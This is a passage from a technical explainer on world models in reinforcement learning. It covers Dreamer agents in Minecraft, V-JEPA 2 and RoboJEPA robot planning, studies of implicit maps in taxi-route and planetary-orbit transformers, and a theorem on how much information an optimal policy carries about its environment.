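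Training the values this way causes a second problem, even with a perfect model. When the model draws "delivered", the real trip still fails 30 per cent of the time, so training moves the value of "delivered" towards 7 instead of 10. The value of "failed" also moves towards 7. The average is right, but the agent can no longer tell a good outcome from a bad one. The researchers recommend using the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary reinforcement-learning method for the values. In simulations, correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved control of a humanoid but made less difference for a dog.

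A model that predicts only one next state can avoid both problems. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can give the correct expected value one step ahead even in a random world. In the bridge example, the model could predict a hidden state worth exactly 7, which corresponds to neither a delivered parcel nor a lost one. Like the courier's running average, this is enough to choose a route but not to recompute the route's value when the payoffs change.

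*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a later version of MuZero that handles chance explicitly. It adds a learned intermediate state between the agent's action and the next state, like the position in a board game after a player moves but before the dice are rolled. Several other successors of MuZero also train the model to predict the features of the next observation, so it can start learning how the world changes before the agent has found much reward.

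## Minecraft diamonds and robot arms: planning in learned simulators

MuZero's model had almost nothing to learn from in games where rewards are rare. A model that also learns to predict what the agent will see can learn from every frame of experience, including those without a reward. The Dreamer agents, which collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, practise inside such a model. V-JEPA 2 uses one to choose each movement of a robot arm, and people can wait until after training to set the robot's goal.

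### How DreamerV3 learns

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) introduced DreamerV3, which consists of three neural networks. The world model predicts the results of actions, the *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates future reward.

The world model compresses each image into a short code and keeps a running memory, which it updates from the previous code and the last action. At each step, it predicts the new code from its memory alone. It then receives the image, computes the actual code, and uses this and the memory to reconstruct the image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue. Training reduces the errors in all of these. A model could predict the codes perfectly by giving every image the same one, so training ignores the difference between the predicted and actual codes once it falls below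 about 1.44 bits. Training then concentrates on the reconstruction, which a constant code would ruin.

Because the model can guess the next code without an image, it can keep going without the game. The training loop uses this ability in step 3:

1. The agent plays, drawing each action from the actor's probabilities, and stores the images, actions and rewards.
2. The world model trains on random stretches of the stored play.
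3. Starting from moments in those stretches, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts the resulting codes and rewards for 16 steps. The researchers call these sequences *imagined*.
4. The critic learns to predict the total reward from each imagined state, and the actor learns to favour actions that led to more reward than the critic expected.
5. The agent returns to the game with the improved actor.

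In Minecraft, 16 steps take less than a second, so the critic's estimate for the last state has to account for all later rewards. Suppose an imagined sequence contains a reward of 1 and the critic values its last state at 2. Without discounting, the sequence is worth 3. If the critic valued the first state at 2.5, training makes the actor more likely to choose those actions again.

During play, DreamerV3's actor responds to each situation without planning ahead. Zhu distinguishes between using a world model to generate simulated experience for training a policy, as DreamerV3 does, and using one to plan at the moment of action.

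The researchers also trained versions of the model in which either the images or the rewards and values could not shape its codes. Performance depended mostly on learning from the images. This is the reverse of MuZero, whose model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the reward.

### Twelve rewards on the way to a diamond

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, use that to mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe, and find a diamond deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. The world is randomly generated for each episode.

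In each episode, DreamerV3 received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. Its reward also fell by 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and rose by 0.01 for each one it recovered. The game already tracks these items, so the designers did not have to specify what counts as a diamond, which would be much harder to do for physical diamonds.

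The eleven earlier rewards matter a great deal because the discount factor is 0.997 per step. At 20 steps per second, a diamond 20 minutes away is worth 0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻³², at the start of the episode, while a log one minute away is worth about 0.03. An agent rewarded only for diamonds would also have to find one by luck before it could learn their value. The list of milestones includes a fact about Minecraft's rules, which items lead to a diamond, but the agent had to discover the recipes and quantities.

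The designers made the game easier in other ways. The agent had 25 actions, some of which crafted a whole item at once, and it received its inventory as numbers along with the screen image. Blocks also broke much faster than usual. Normally a player breaks a block by holding down the mouse button, and the researchers calculate that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would hold it down for 400 consecutive steps less than once in 10⁵⁵⁹ attempts.

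Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each agent trained on a single graphics processor for nine days, and all ten found diamonds. Some of the model-free algorithms that the researchers tuned for comparison made an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. This is strong evidence for DreamerV3 as a whole, though it differs from those algorithms in more than having a model.

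An earlier agent from OpenAI, VPT, had also collected diamonds, but its training needed recordings of human play and 720 processors for nine days. It played a harder version of the game, in which it had to craft items with the mouse and blocks broke at normal speed. Another agent, Voyager, played a much easier version, in which a language model called ready-made scripts that could, for example, find and mine a chosen material within 32 metres.

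### Dreamer 4 learns from recordings

DreamerV3 can try anything in Minecraft because a failed attempt only wastes time, but a half-trained robot can break things. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore set out to train an agent, Dreamer 4, without letting it practice in the game. It learned from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI had recorded from paid players for VPT.

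Its world model first learns to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The network then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining a log or opening a furnace, which the researchers labelled using the game events in the recordings. Finally, the actor practises in the world model, much as in DreamerV3, but the model no longer changes.

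The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes and compared it with agents that only imitated the players. The percentages show how often each agent obtained the item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, without practice in the game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from an untrained network | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
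| Imitation, starting from Dreamer 4's world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, with imagined practice | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

Learning to predict video evidently helped even before the agent practised in the model, because it gave imitation a much better starting point. Practising in the model then raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 16.9 to 29 per cent. That increase is better evidence that this practice helped than the diamonds are, since the agent found diamonds in only seven episodes.

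These results are hard to compare with DreamerV3's. Unlike DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 saw only the screen and had to craft items with the mouse. It learned from the recordings how to hold down a button, which DreamerV3 could never have discovered by chance. DreamerV3 also had to work out the steps to a diamond itself, while Dreamer 4's designers gave it 25 subtasks, with quantities, to complete in order: mine ten logs, make twenty planks, make a crafting table, and so on up to the diamond.

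The model got most of the benefit of action labels from a relatively small number of them. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept all the video but gave the model the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. On two standard measures of how closely predicted frames match real ones, the model achieved 85 and 100 per cent of the improvement that the full set of actions brought. With ten hours of actions, it achieved 53 and 75 per cent. When the model had actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it still achieved 76 and 80 per cent in two other regions, filled with lava or black towers, for which it had only unlabelled video. This is promising for robots, because videos of people doing things are much more plentiful than recordings of motor commands. But the experiment measured only prediction, and the agent that found diamonds was trained with the actions for all the recordings.

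A person can also play inside the model, which is a good test of whether it has learned the game's rules or merely produces plausible video. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, in Dreamer 4's model, but only five in the best earlier model tested. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to add large structures that the player hadn't built. But Dreamer 4's model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and it sometimes changes items in the inventory for no reason.

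### V-JEPA 2 receives its goal as a photograph

Both Dreamer agents learned what to achieve during training. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a model without any reward.

Training began with more than a million hours of internet video. An encoder network turns images into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each part of the scene. The system learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video. A system that predicts pixels has to try to get every leaf on a tree right, whereas one that predicts features can ignore details that are impossible to predict.

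Internet video shows how things move but not which motor commands would move them, so the researchers froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. This network takes the features of the current image, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the features of the next image, a quarter of a second later. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. The recordings included both successes and failures, all unlabeled.

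When the robot is about to act, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder converts it into features, z_g, and the robot looks for actions that minimise

distance = ‖P(actions) − z_g‖₁

where P(actions) is the network's prediction of the features after those actions and ‖ ‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose there were only two features and the photograph had the values (3, 1). An action with predicted features (2, 1) would have a distance of 1 + 0 = 1, and an action with predicted features (0, 3) would have a distance of 3 + 2 = 5, so the robot would prefer the first. The real calculation adds up differences over about 360,000 numbers.

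The robot can't try every action, so it draws 800 at random, keeps those with the smallest distances, and draws the next 800 from around them. After ten rounds it carries out the resulting action, takes a new image and starts again. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds. The same method took four minutes per action with Cosmos, a model that generates video, even with a tenth as many actions to compare.

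Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a policy that learned by imitation and also accepts goal images. The table gives the average success rates:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
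| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

The results in the last two rows are less impressive than they look, because the robot was given intermediate goals. For these tasks it received three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and it switched between them on a fixed timetable. With only the last photograph, a robot that looks one action ahead may have no reason to go to the cup first, since approaching the cup does not make the scene look more like the photograph. The extra photographs show that the arm must grip a cup before moving it, much as the milestone rewards gave DreamerV3 the information that iron comes before diamonds.

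### What it takes to change the objective

To make DreamerV3 build houses instead of finding diamonds, its designers could keep the part of the model that predicts images, but they would have to write new rewards and train a new reward predictor, critic and actor. The model might also be poor at predicting houses, because it learned from the experience of an agent that was looking for diamonds. Dreamer 4 is somewhat more flexible because its designers can reorder its 20 tasks, but a new task requires new labels and more training.

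V-JEPA 2 needs only a new photograph to pursue a new goal. Its model predicts outcomes without ranking them, so the same predictions can be used for any goal that a photograph can show. The courier with a model could likewise change routes on the morning the customer introduced a charge.

A photograph is a rather crude way to state a goal, though. It can't express "use whichever cup is closest", "don't spill anything" or "fill as many cups as possible". It also includes irrelevant details, such as the position of the arm, which count towards the distance. If the encoder's features didn't record whether a cup was full, no photograph could make fullness part of the goal.

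Designers also choose how to measure the distance between features, and that measure can mislead a planner even when its predictions are perfect. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that such distances give weak guidance when the robot is far from the goal. For some models, the distance tracked the hand's progress poorly even when the researchers computed it from real images, so prediction errors could not be the whole explanation. One response is to train the features to reflect physical positions and motions. A system that does this, in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), succeeded on 98 per cent of trials in a block-pushing task and 87 per cent in a task with a cube.

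Language may eventually be a more convenient way to give goals. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes a component that turns a written instruction and the current scene into goal features, along with higher planning levels that propose sub-goals for a fixed world model.

### One photograph and no sub-goals

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest model of this kind so far, with 8 billion parameters. Its training data include 6,692 hours of robot actions from 12 types of robot, more than a hundred times as many as V-JEPA 2's. The researchers gave the model a single photograph of the desired result and no sub-goals. On a real arm, it grasped objects in 67 per cent of trials, lifted them in 50 per cent, and picked them up and placed them elsewhere in 27 per cent.

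Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a policy that follows written instructions. It succeeded in 5, 0 and 53 per cent of trials on the same three tasks. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, because the two systems received their goals in different forms and had different training. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot data, which mostly show pick-and-place. If so, its failure illustrates the advantage of planning, since RoboJEPA doesn't need examples labelled with the task's name. But RoboJEPA's 27 per cent is a low success rate for moving an object across a table, and it suggests that much of V-JEPA 2's success depended on the extra photographs.

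In simulation, models gained abilities in a regular order as the researchers used more computation for training. They first learned to move the hand, then to move while holding an object, then to get round an obstacle, and finally to push an object towards a target. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations succeeded at pushing. Making the models larger may not be enough to continue this trend, because their prediction errors are already close to the minimum that the researchers' fitted curve gives for the current data. The researchers conclude that further progress will probably require more varied experience.

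It is also hard to check what such a model has learned. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of world models, notes that models of this type produce no pictures a person could inspect. Zholus and colleagues had to train a separate network to turn the predicted features back into video.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

An agent that optimises inside a learned model searches for the plan with the highest predicted value, which may be high only because the model is wrong. Suppose a planner can choose a familiar plan worth 6, which the model predicts exactly, or one of many unfamiliar plans. Each unfamiliar plan is actually worth 5, but its predicted value has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.

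| Unfamiliar plans considered | Chance that one looks better than the familiar plan | Average predicted worth of the best-looking one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 82% | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 8.2 |

The planner does worse the harder it searches, which could not happen with a perfect model. The same effect occurs in Q-learning, where taking the max over noisy estimates overrates a state, but it is much stronger in a planner that compares thousands of candidates.

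A policy that practises in a model can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In Minecraft, breaking stone yields cobblestone only if the player uses a pickaxe. If DreamerV3's model wrongly predicted cobblestone for bare hands, the actor would learn in imagination to punch stone. It would then get nothing when it tried this in the game, and the record of that failure would help correct the model. Dreamer 4 can't correct itself this way, and its recordings may not help either, because people who know the game rarely punch stone.

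Hafner and colleagues therefore built other safeguards into Dreamer 4. During imagined practice, a penalty keeps the actor close to the policy that imitates the players, so it mostly stays in situations that appear in the model's training data. When the researchers taught the agent its tasks, they took half of the training sequences from stretches of the recordings in which a player completed one of the tasks, and the other half at random from all the play. The agent learned to imitate only from the first half. The model learned to predict only from the second, because a model trained on too many successes would predict success where ordinary play would fail.

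The robot systems use similar precautions. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in the training data and the model predicted them less reliably. The robot also takes a new image after every action, so an error in one prediction does not carry over into the next plan.

This doesn't help when a task requires the robot to look many steps ahead, because each prediction builds on the errors of the previous one. V-JEPA 2's training included sequences of two predictions, in which the second used the first as its input. Zholus and colleagues found that these sequences were too short for getting around an obstacle, and that small models often beat large ones at that task. When they extended the sequences to ten predictions in the last phase of training, errors built up more slowly and larger models became reliably better.

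Designers can also train several models and lower the score of any plan the models disagree about. In the example above, subtracting 3 from the score of every unfamiliar plan would reduce the chance of choosing one from over 99.9 per cent to about 3 per cent, even with 1,000 to choose from. But if a single unfamiliar plan were actually worth 8, the planner would now choose it only 16 per cent of the time. Any rule that keeps an agent close to its data will sometimes make it reject a better plan. An agent like DreamerV3 can find out whether a plan is better by trying it, if failure is acceptable.

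## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without the right model

A learned model can predict familiar data well and still be wrong about the rules that produced them. The network that learned to plan in Sokoban contained many of the game's rules, but two studies led by Keyon Vafa found networks that predicted almost perfectly even though their implicit models were badly wrong. One network gave directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and the other predicted the orbits of planets.

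### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next item in the list. The training data did not include the map itself. One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered distances, and one from random walks through the city.

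The first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of trips it had not seen. The next turn it predicted as most likely was almost always legal, and a linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal state in 91 per cent of cases.

Legal next moves are weak evidence of a good model, though. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random has a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because the columns are hardly ever full. Vafa and colleagues therefore designed two stricter tests:

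- The *compression* test takes two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the network should accept the same ones.
- The *distinction* test takes two routes that lead to different situations. Some continuations are legal after only one of them, and the network should accept them only there.

The network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

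| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: share of the network's differences that are real | Distinction: share of real differences found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Some of these low scores exaggerate the problem. A network that had learned the map and predicted shortest routes perfectly would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way, so it would also miss many real differences. In the compression test, a pair of routes also fails if the network accepts even one continuation after one route but not the other. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes the probability threshold as a sensitive choice and avoids using one.

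*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that the result depends strongly on the length of the trip. With 12-move routes, 98 per cent of pairs passed when the destination was at most four moves away, but only 17 per cent passed when it was more than 60 moves away. On the long trips, the network made only about 9 illegal moves per thousand, but that amounts to an average of 0.8 illegal moves over a typical continuation of 85 moves.

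The reconstructed street map is better evidence that the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips by a system with the right map. Vafa and colleagues sampled routes from the random-walk network and used an algorithm to draw the streets these routes required, adding a false street only when the real ones could not explain a turn. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. When the researchers instead randomly corrupted correct routes at the same error rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

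The researchers also forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. When they did this at 1 per cent of turns, less than once per trip on average, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. At 10 per cent of turns, it fell to 8 per cent. A driver with a map could work out a new route from wherever the detour led.

The random-walk network, however, produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its turns were subject to detours, even though its reconstructed map was also incoherent. Its training routes wandered all over the city, so they included the kinds of unusual positions that detours produce. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where a network trained on synthetic games handled forced moves and one trained on championship games failed immediately. Varied training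 data seems to have mattered more for handling detours than a coherent map did.

Changes to the training method can help too. A transformer can look back at every earlier turn, so training doesn't force it to keep a compact record of where the taxi is. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second training task, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next item. They prove that if both tasks succeed perfectly, the internal state contains everything from the past that is useful for predicting the future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks handled detours on the Manhattan data more robustly when they were trained to predict several items ahead and were also trained on internal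 states.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the force that explains them.

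The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so each position became a pair of symbols, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

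To find out what the network had learned, the researchers used what they call an *inductive bias probe*. The idea is that a learner's assumptions show in how it generalises from a few examples. The probe has four steps:

1. Choose a world model to test. For orbits, its state consists of the planets' relative positions, velocities and masses.
2. Make up a small set of examples in which the correct answer depends only on the state.
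3. Train the network further on these examples and record its answers for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many made-up sets, and check whether inputs with similar states consistently get similar answers and inputs with different states get different ones.

For example, suppose an agent moves along a line of five squares. The moves "right, right, left" end on the same square as the single move "right". Under any made-up rule that labels each square 0 or 1, a network that generalises by position should give both sequences the same label. On a scale from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating sequences that end on the same square alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that end on different squares. Yet its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

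In Othello, the network often grouped together different boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained it to output the whole board, its incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Like MuZero's model, a network trained to predict legal moves can leave out whatever does not affect its predictions.

On the orbit data, the probe used 100 made-up sets of 100 examples. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers then trained it to output the force on each planet, and used a program to search for formulas that described its answers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems. Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them.

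| Sample | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas do not include distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that had access to the true states, the search found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but this goes further than the evidence. All five samples came from the same distribution, and the same trained network produced the answers. If no simple expression fits, a formula search can easily return a different expression each time, so the table shows only that the network had no simple law.

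The force's size was also hard to predict for a reason that has little to do with gravity. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same orbit around a much heavier star, so the positions reveal very little about the planet's mass, m₁. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the network two correct forces from each test system and, in another experiment, by using pairs of bodies with similar masses. The network still did not recover the law. It also did badly at predicting the force's direction, which is towards the star whatever the masses.

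A smaller test gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in a solar system and ten of the 450 force values. Each model had to fill in the rest without being told that the values were forces. Most of their answers were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training text, so the result suggests that they failed to recognise that it applied.

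### Getting a network to recover the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the bins. A transformer starts with unrelated descriptions of neighbouring bins and has to learn that they are close together. Vafa and colleagues' network had only partly learned this, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clumps in its internal map. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly compute distances or a force that depends on them.

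Liu and colleagues therefore gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, so they added noise to the positions during training to make the network more robust to errors. The network then predicted orbits well but still didn't learn Newton's law. With 100 past positions as input, it instead modeled orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions from its internal state almost perfectly, and the force less accurately.

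The researchers then let the network see only the last two positions. The force now appeared almost perfectly, with a fit of about 0.999 on a scale where 1 is exact, compared with about 0.9 for the longer history. Newton's law makes two positions sufficient when the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where gravity gives it an acceleration of 1 towards the star, and the time step Δt is 0.2. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Without gravity, it would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals. A network given only two positions has to compute something like this pull, because it has too little of the orbit to fit an ellipse.

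The fix relies on the designer knowing that the law makes the next position depend only on the present position and velocity. It also relies on simpler data, because the star had the same mass in all of Liu and colleagues' orbits, whereas its mass varied in Vafa and colleagues' data. With varying mass, a network would need at least a third position to work out how strongly the star pulls. The network with the longer history predicted orbits more accurately far ahead, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour Kepler's model over Newton's.

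In another reply, *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models*, Gao, Spratling and Gionfrida (2025) kept the data but changed the architecture. They modified how a transformer weights earlier items so that it ignores the less relevant ones and concentrates on the rest. When they repeated the force test with the star's mass fixed, the formula search returned 27.02 × m₁/r², which has the right form, but the true constant is 39.48. The method with access to the true states gave 25.85, so the error in the constant may come from the procedure rather than the network.

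Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, had more limited success. They described planets by their position relative to the star and trained the network to predict how its internal description of each planet changes over time. They then scored the direction of the predicted forces, with 1 meaning the correct direction and 0 meaning perpendicular to it. The average score rose from 0.34 to 0.54. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the score was 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the ordinary network. These figures come from a single training run.

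Better prediction did not always mean better physics in their experiments. Letting the network calculate with the distances and relative motions of pairs of bodies cut the error in predicted positions by more than two thirds, but it also made the planets' angular momentum, which should stay constant, drift more than before.

A designer can also build more of the relevant physics into a model. According to Vafa and colleagues, the earlier system described in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) recovered the law of gravity with Newton's laws of motion already in its architecture. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) warns that building in physics too rigidly can hide the effect a scientist hopes to discover.

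Learning to predict can sometimes teach a model physical laws, despite the orbit result. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tested video models without special training in physics. Given two seconds of video, five of six pretrained models reproduced all three tiers of laws in the test, including a softening effect that their training data barely showed. Two models trained from scratch fitted the data more closely but failed on unfamiliar scenes.

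### Agents that were offered a simulator

If a network's implicit model is unreliable, a designer could give the agent a separate simulator. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine models that handle both language and images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake, navigate rooms, move objects with a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles. Before each real action, they could try an action in an exact copy of the environment. The table gives their average success rates and the share of runs in which they used the simulator at least once.

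| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | over 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

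The simulator was perfect in these tasks, so its errors cannot explain the results. Agents often went in loops or kept revising their plans without progress, and those that called the simulator more often tended to do worse. Forcing them to simulate before every action lowered their success rate further. The researchers also gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Access to it changed average accuracy by at most one percentage point, and GPT-5 never used it.

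AlphaZero also had an exact simulator, but its designers had written a search procedure for choosing which moves to try and combining the results. Qian and colleagues' agents had only instructions and demonstrations, and had to work out what to simulate and when to stop. Qian and colleagues suggest training agents to do this.

The two GPT-5 models were the newest in the study and the only ones whose average improved. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent in Sokoban, but fell slightly in navigation. This may be an early sign that stronger models make better use of simulators, but the average gains were only one or two points. Qian and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini, and their results are a poor guide to what models released since GPT-5 can do.

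### When a wrong model is good enough

The taxi network's predictions are also its choices of turn, so the study bears directly on acting. On ordinary trips, the network's faulty model hardly hurt its performance. The orbit network made no choices, and its data contained no actions. Chu and colleagues distinguish a predictor, which forecasts the next step, from a simulator, which can follow different courses of action over many steps without breaking the laws of its world. A network can predict orbits very well and still be useless as a simulator.

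Suppose the task were to steer a spacecraft. While it coasts, Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict its path. Firing the engine moves it onto a new ellipse, and a network that fits a curve to the last 100 positions will then predict the path wrongly, because some of those positions are from before the burn. A network that computes the force needs only the spacecraft's position and new velocity. Liu and colleagues likewise suspect that a model of forces would work much better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

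A detour is a milder change than a street closure, because it puts the taxi in an unfamiliar position on the same streets. If the city closes a bridge, a driver who hears about it can cross it off the map, as the courier with a model changed one entry, but the taxi network would probably need new training routes that avoid the bridge. The random-walk network shows that broad experience can make up for an incoherent map when the streets stay the same, but none of these experiments tested whether it also helps when the streets change.

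## One fixed objective: how much an optimal policy must reflect its world

The taxi network gave good directions around Manhattan with an incoherent map, so an agent can succeed at a task without a complete model of its world. Its choices must still reflect that world to some degree. For an agent with one objective in an unchanging world, a recent theorem gives the exact amount of information about the world that perfect success requires, and it is small. An agent that must keep succeeding while parts of its world change has to reflect far more information about it.

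### The information in an optimal policy

Suppose a pump is either running or jammed. Every hour an attendant sets it to high or low, and each hour of running earns a reward of 1. Four numbers describe this world completely: the chance that the pump will be running an hour later, for each state and each setting. In each state, the best policy picks the setting that gives the higher chance.

An engineer who knows nothing about the pump treats all combinations of the four chances as equally likely. She then learns that the best policy is "high when running, low when jammed". This rules out the half of possible worlds in which low works better on a running pump, and then the half of the remaining worlds in which high works better on a jammed pump. Each halving gives her one bit of information, so she gains two bits. The *mutual information* between the policy and the world is this gain, averaged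 over all the policies that could have been best.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, extended this calculation to worlds of any finite size. If a world has n states and m actions, and all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely to begin with, the optimal policy carries exactly

n log₂ m

bits about the world. The reward can be any function of the state that is not the same everywhere. The figure is also the same whether the agent discounts later rewards, adds them up over a fixed number of steps or maximises their long-run average. (If the agent acts for only one step, it must have some chance of starting in every state.)

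The proof counts policies. A policy here fixes one action for each state, so with m actions and n states there are mⁿ policies. Harwood and colleagues first show that almost every world has a single best policy, because a tie requires two policies to have exactly equal values, which is as unlikely as drawing the same real number twice.

They then show that every policy is best in an equal share of worlds. Take all the worlds in which "high when running, low when jammed" is best, and swap the effects of the two settings on a jammed pump. In the swapped worlds, "always high" does what the first policy did before, so it is best. Swapping doesn't change the total share of these worlds, so the two policies are best in equal shares of worlds, and the same argument works for any other pair of policies, using a similar swap. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part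 in mⁿ, which provides n log₂ m bits of information about the world.

With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion policies, so specifying the best one takes 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. The world has 100 pairs of state and action, each with 20 transition probabilities. Those 20 add up to 1, so only 19 are independent, which makes 1,900 in all. Recording even one bit about each would take about 41 times as many bits as specifying the policy. With 200 states and the same 5 actions, the policy takes 464 bits and the world has 199,000 independent probabilities.

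### Why the bits need not predict anything

Writing down the policy itself, as a table with one of five actions for each of 20 states, also takes 46 bits. The theorem shows that none of this table is redundant, but it doesn't imply that the agent contains anything else. For example, an attendant with a card that reads "running: high; jammed: low" has both bits about the pump but may not know what either setting does.

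The bits tell the engineer only how the settings compare. She knows that high is better than low for a running pump, but the two chances could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.02 and 0.01. Given her prior, her best estimate for the better setting rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which would be badly wrong in the second case. She can infer even this only because she knows what earns the reward and that the policy is optimal. If the reward were for keeping the pump jammed, the same card would imply the opposite.

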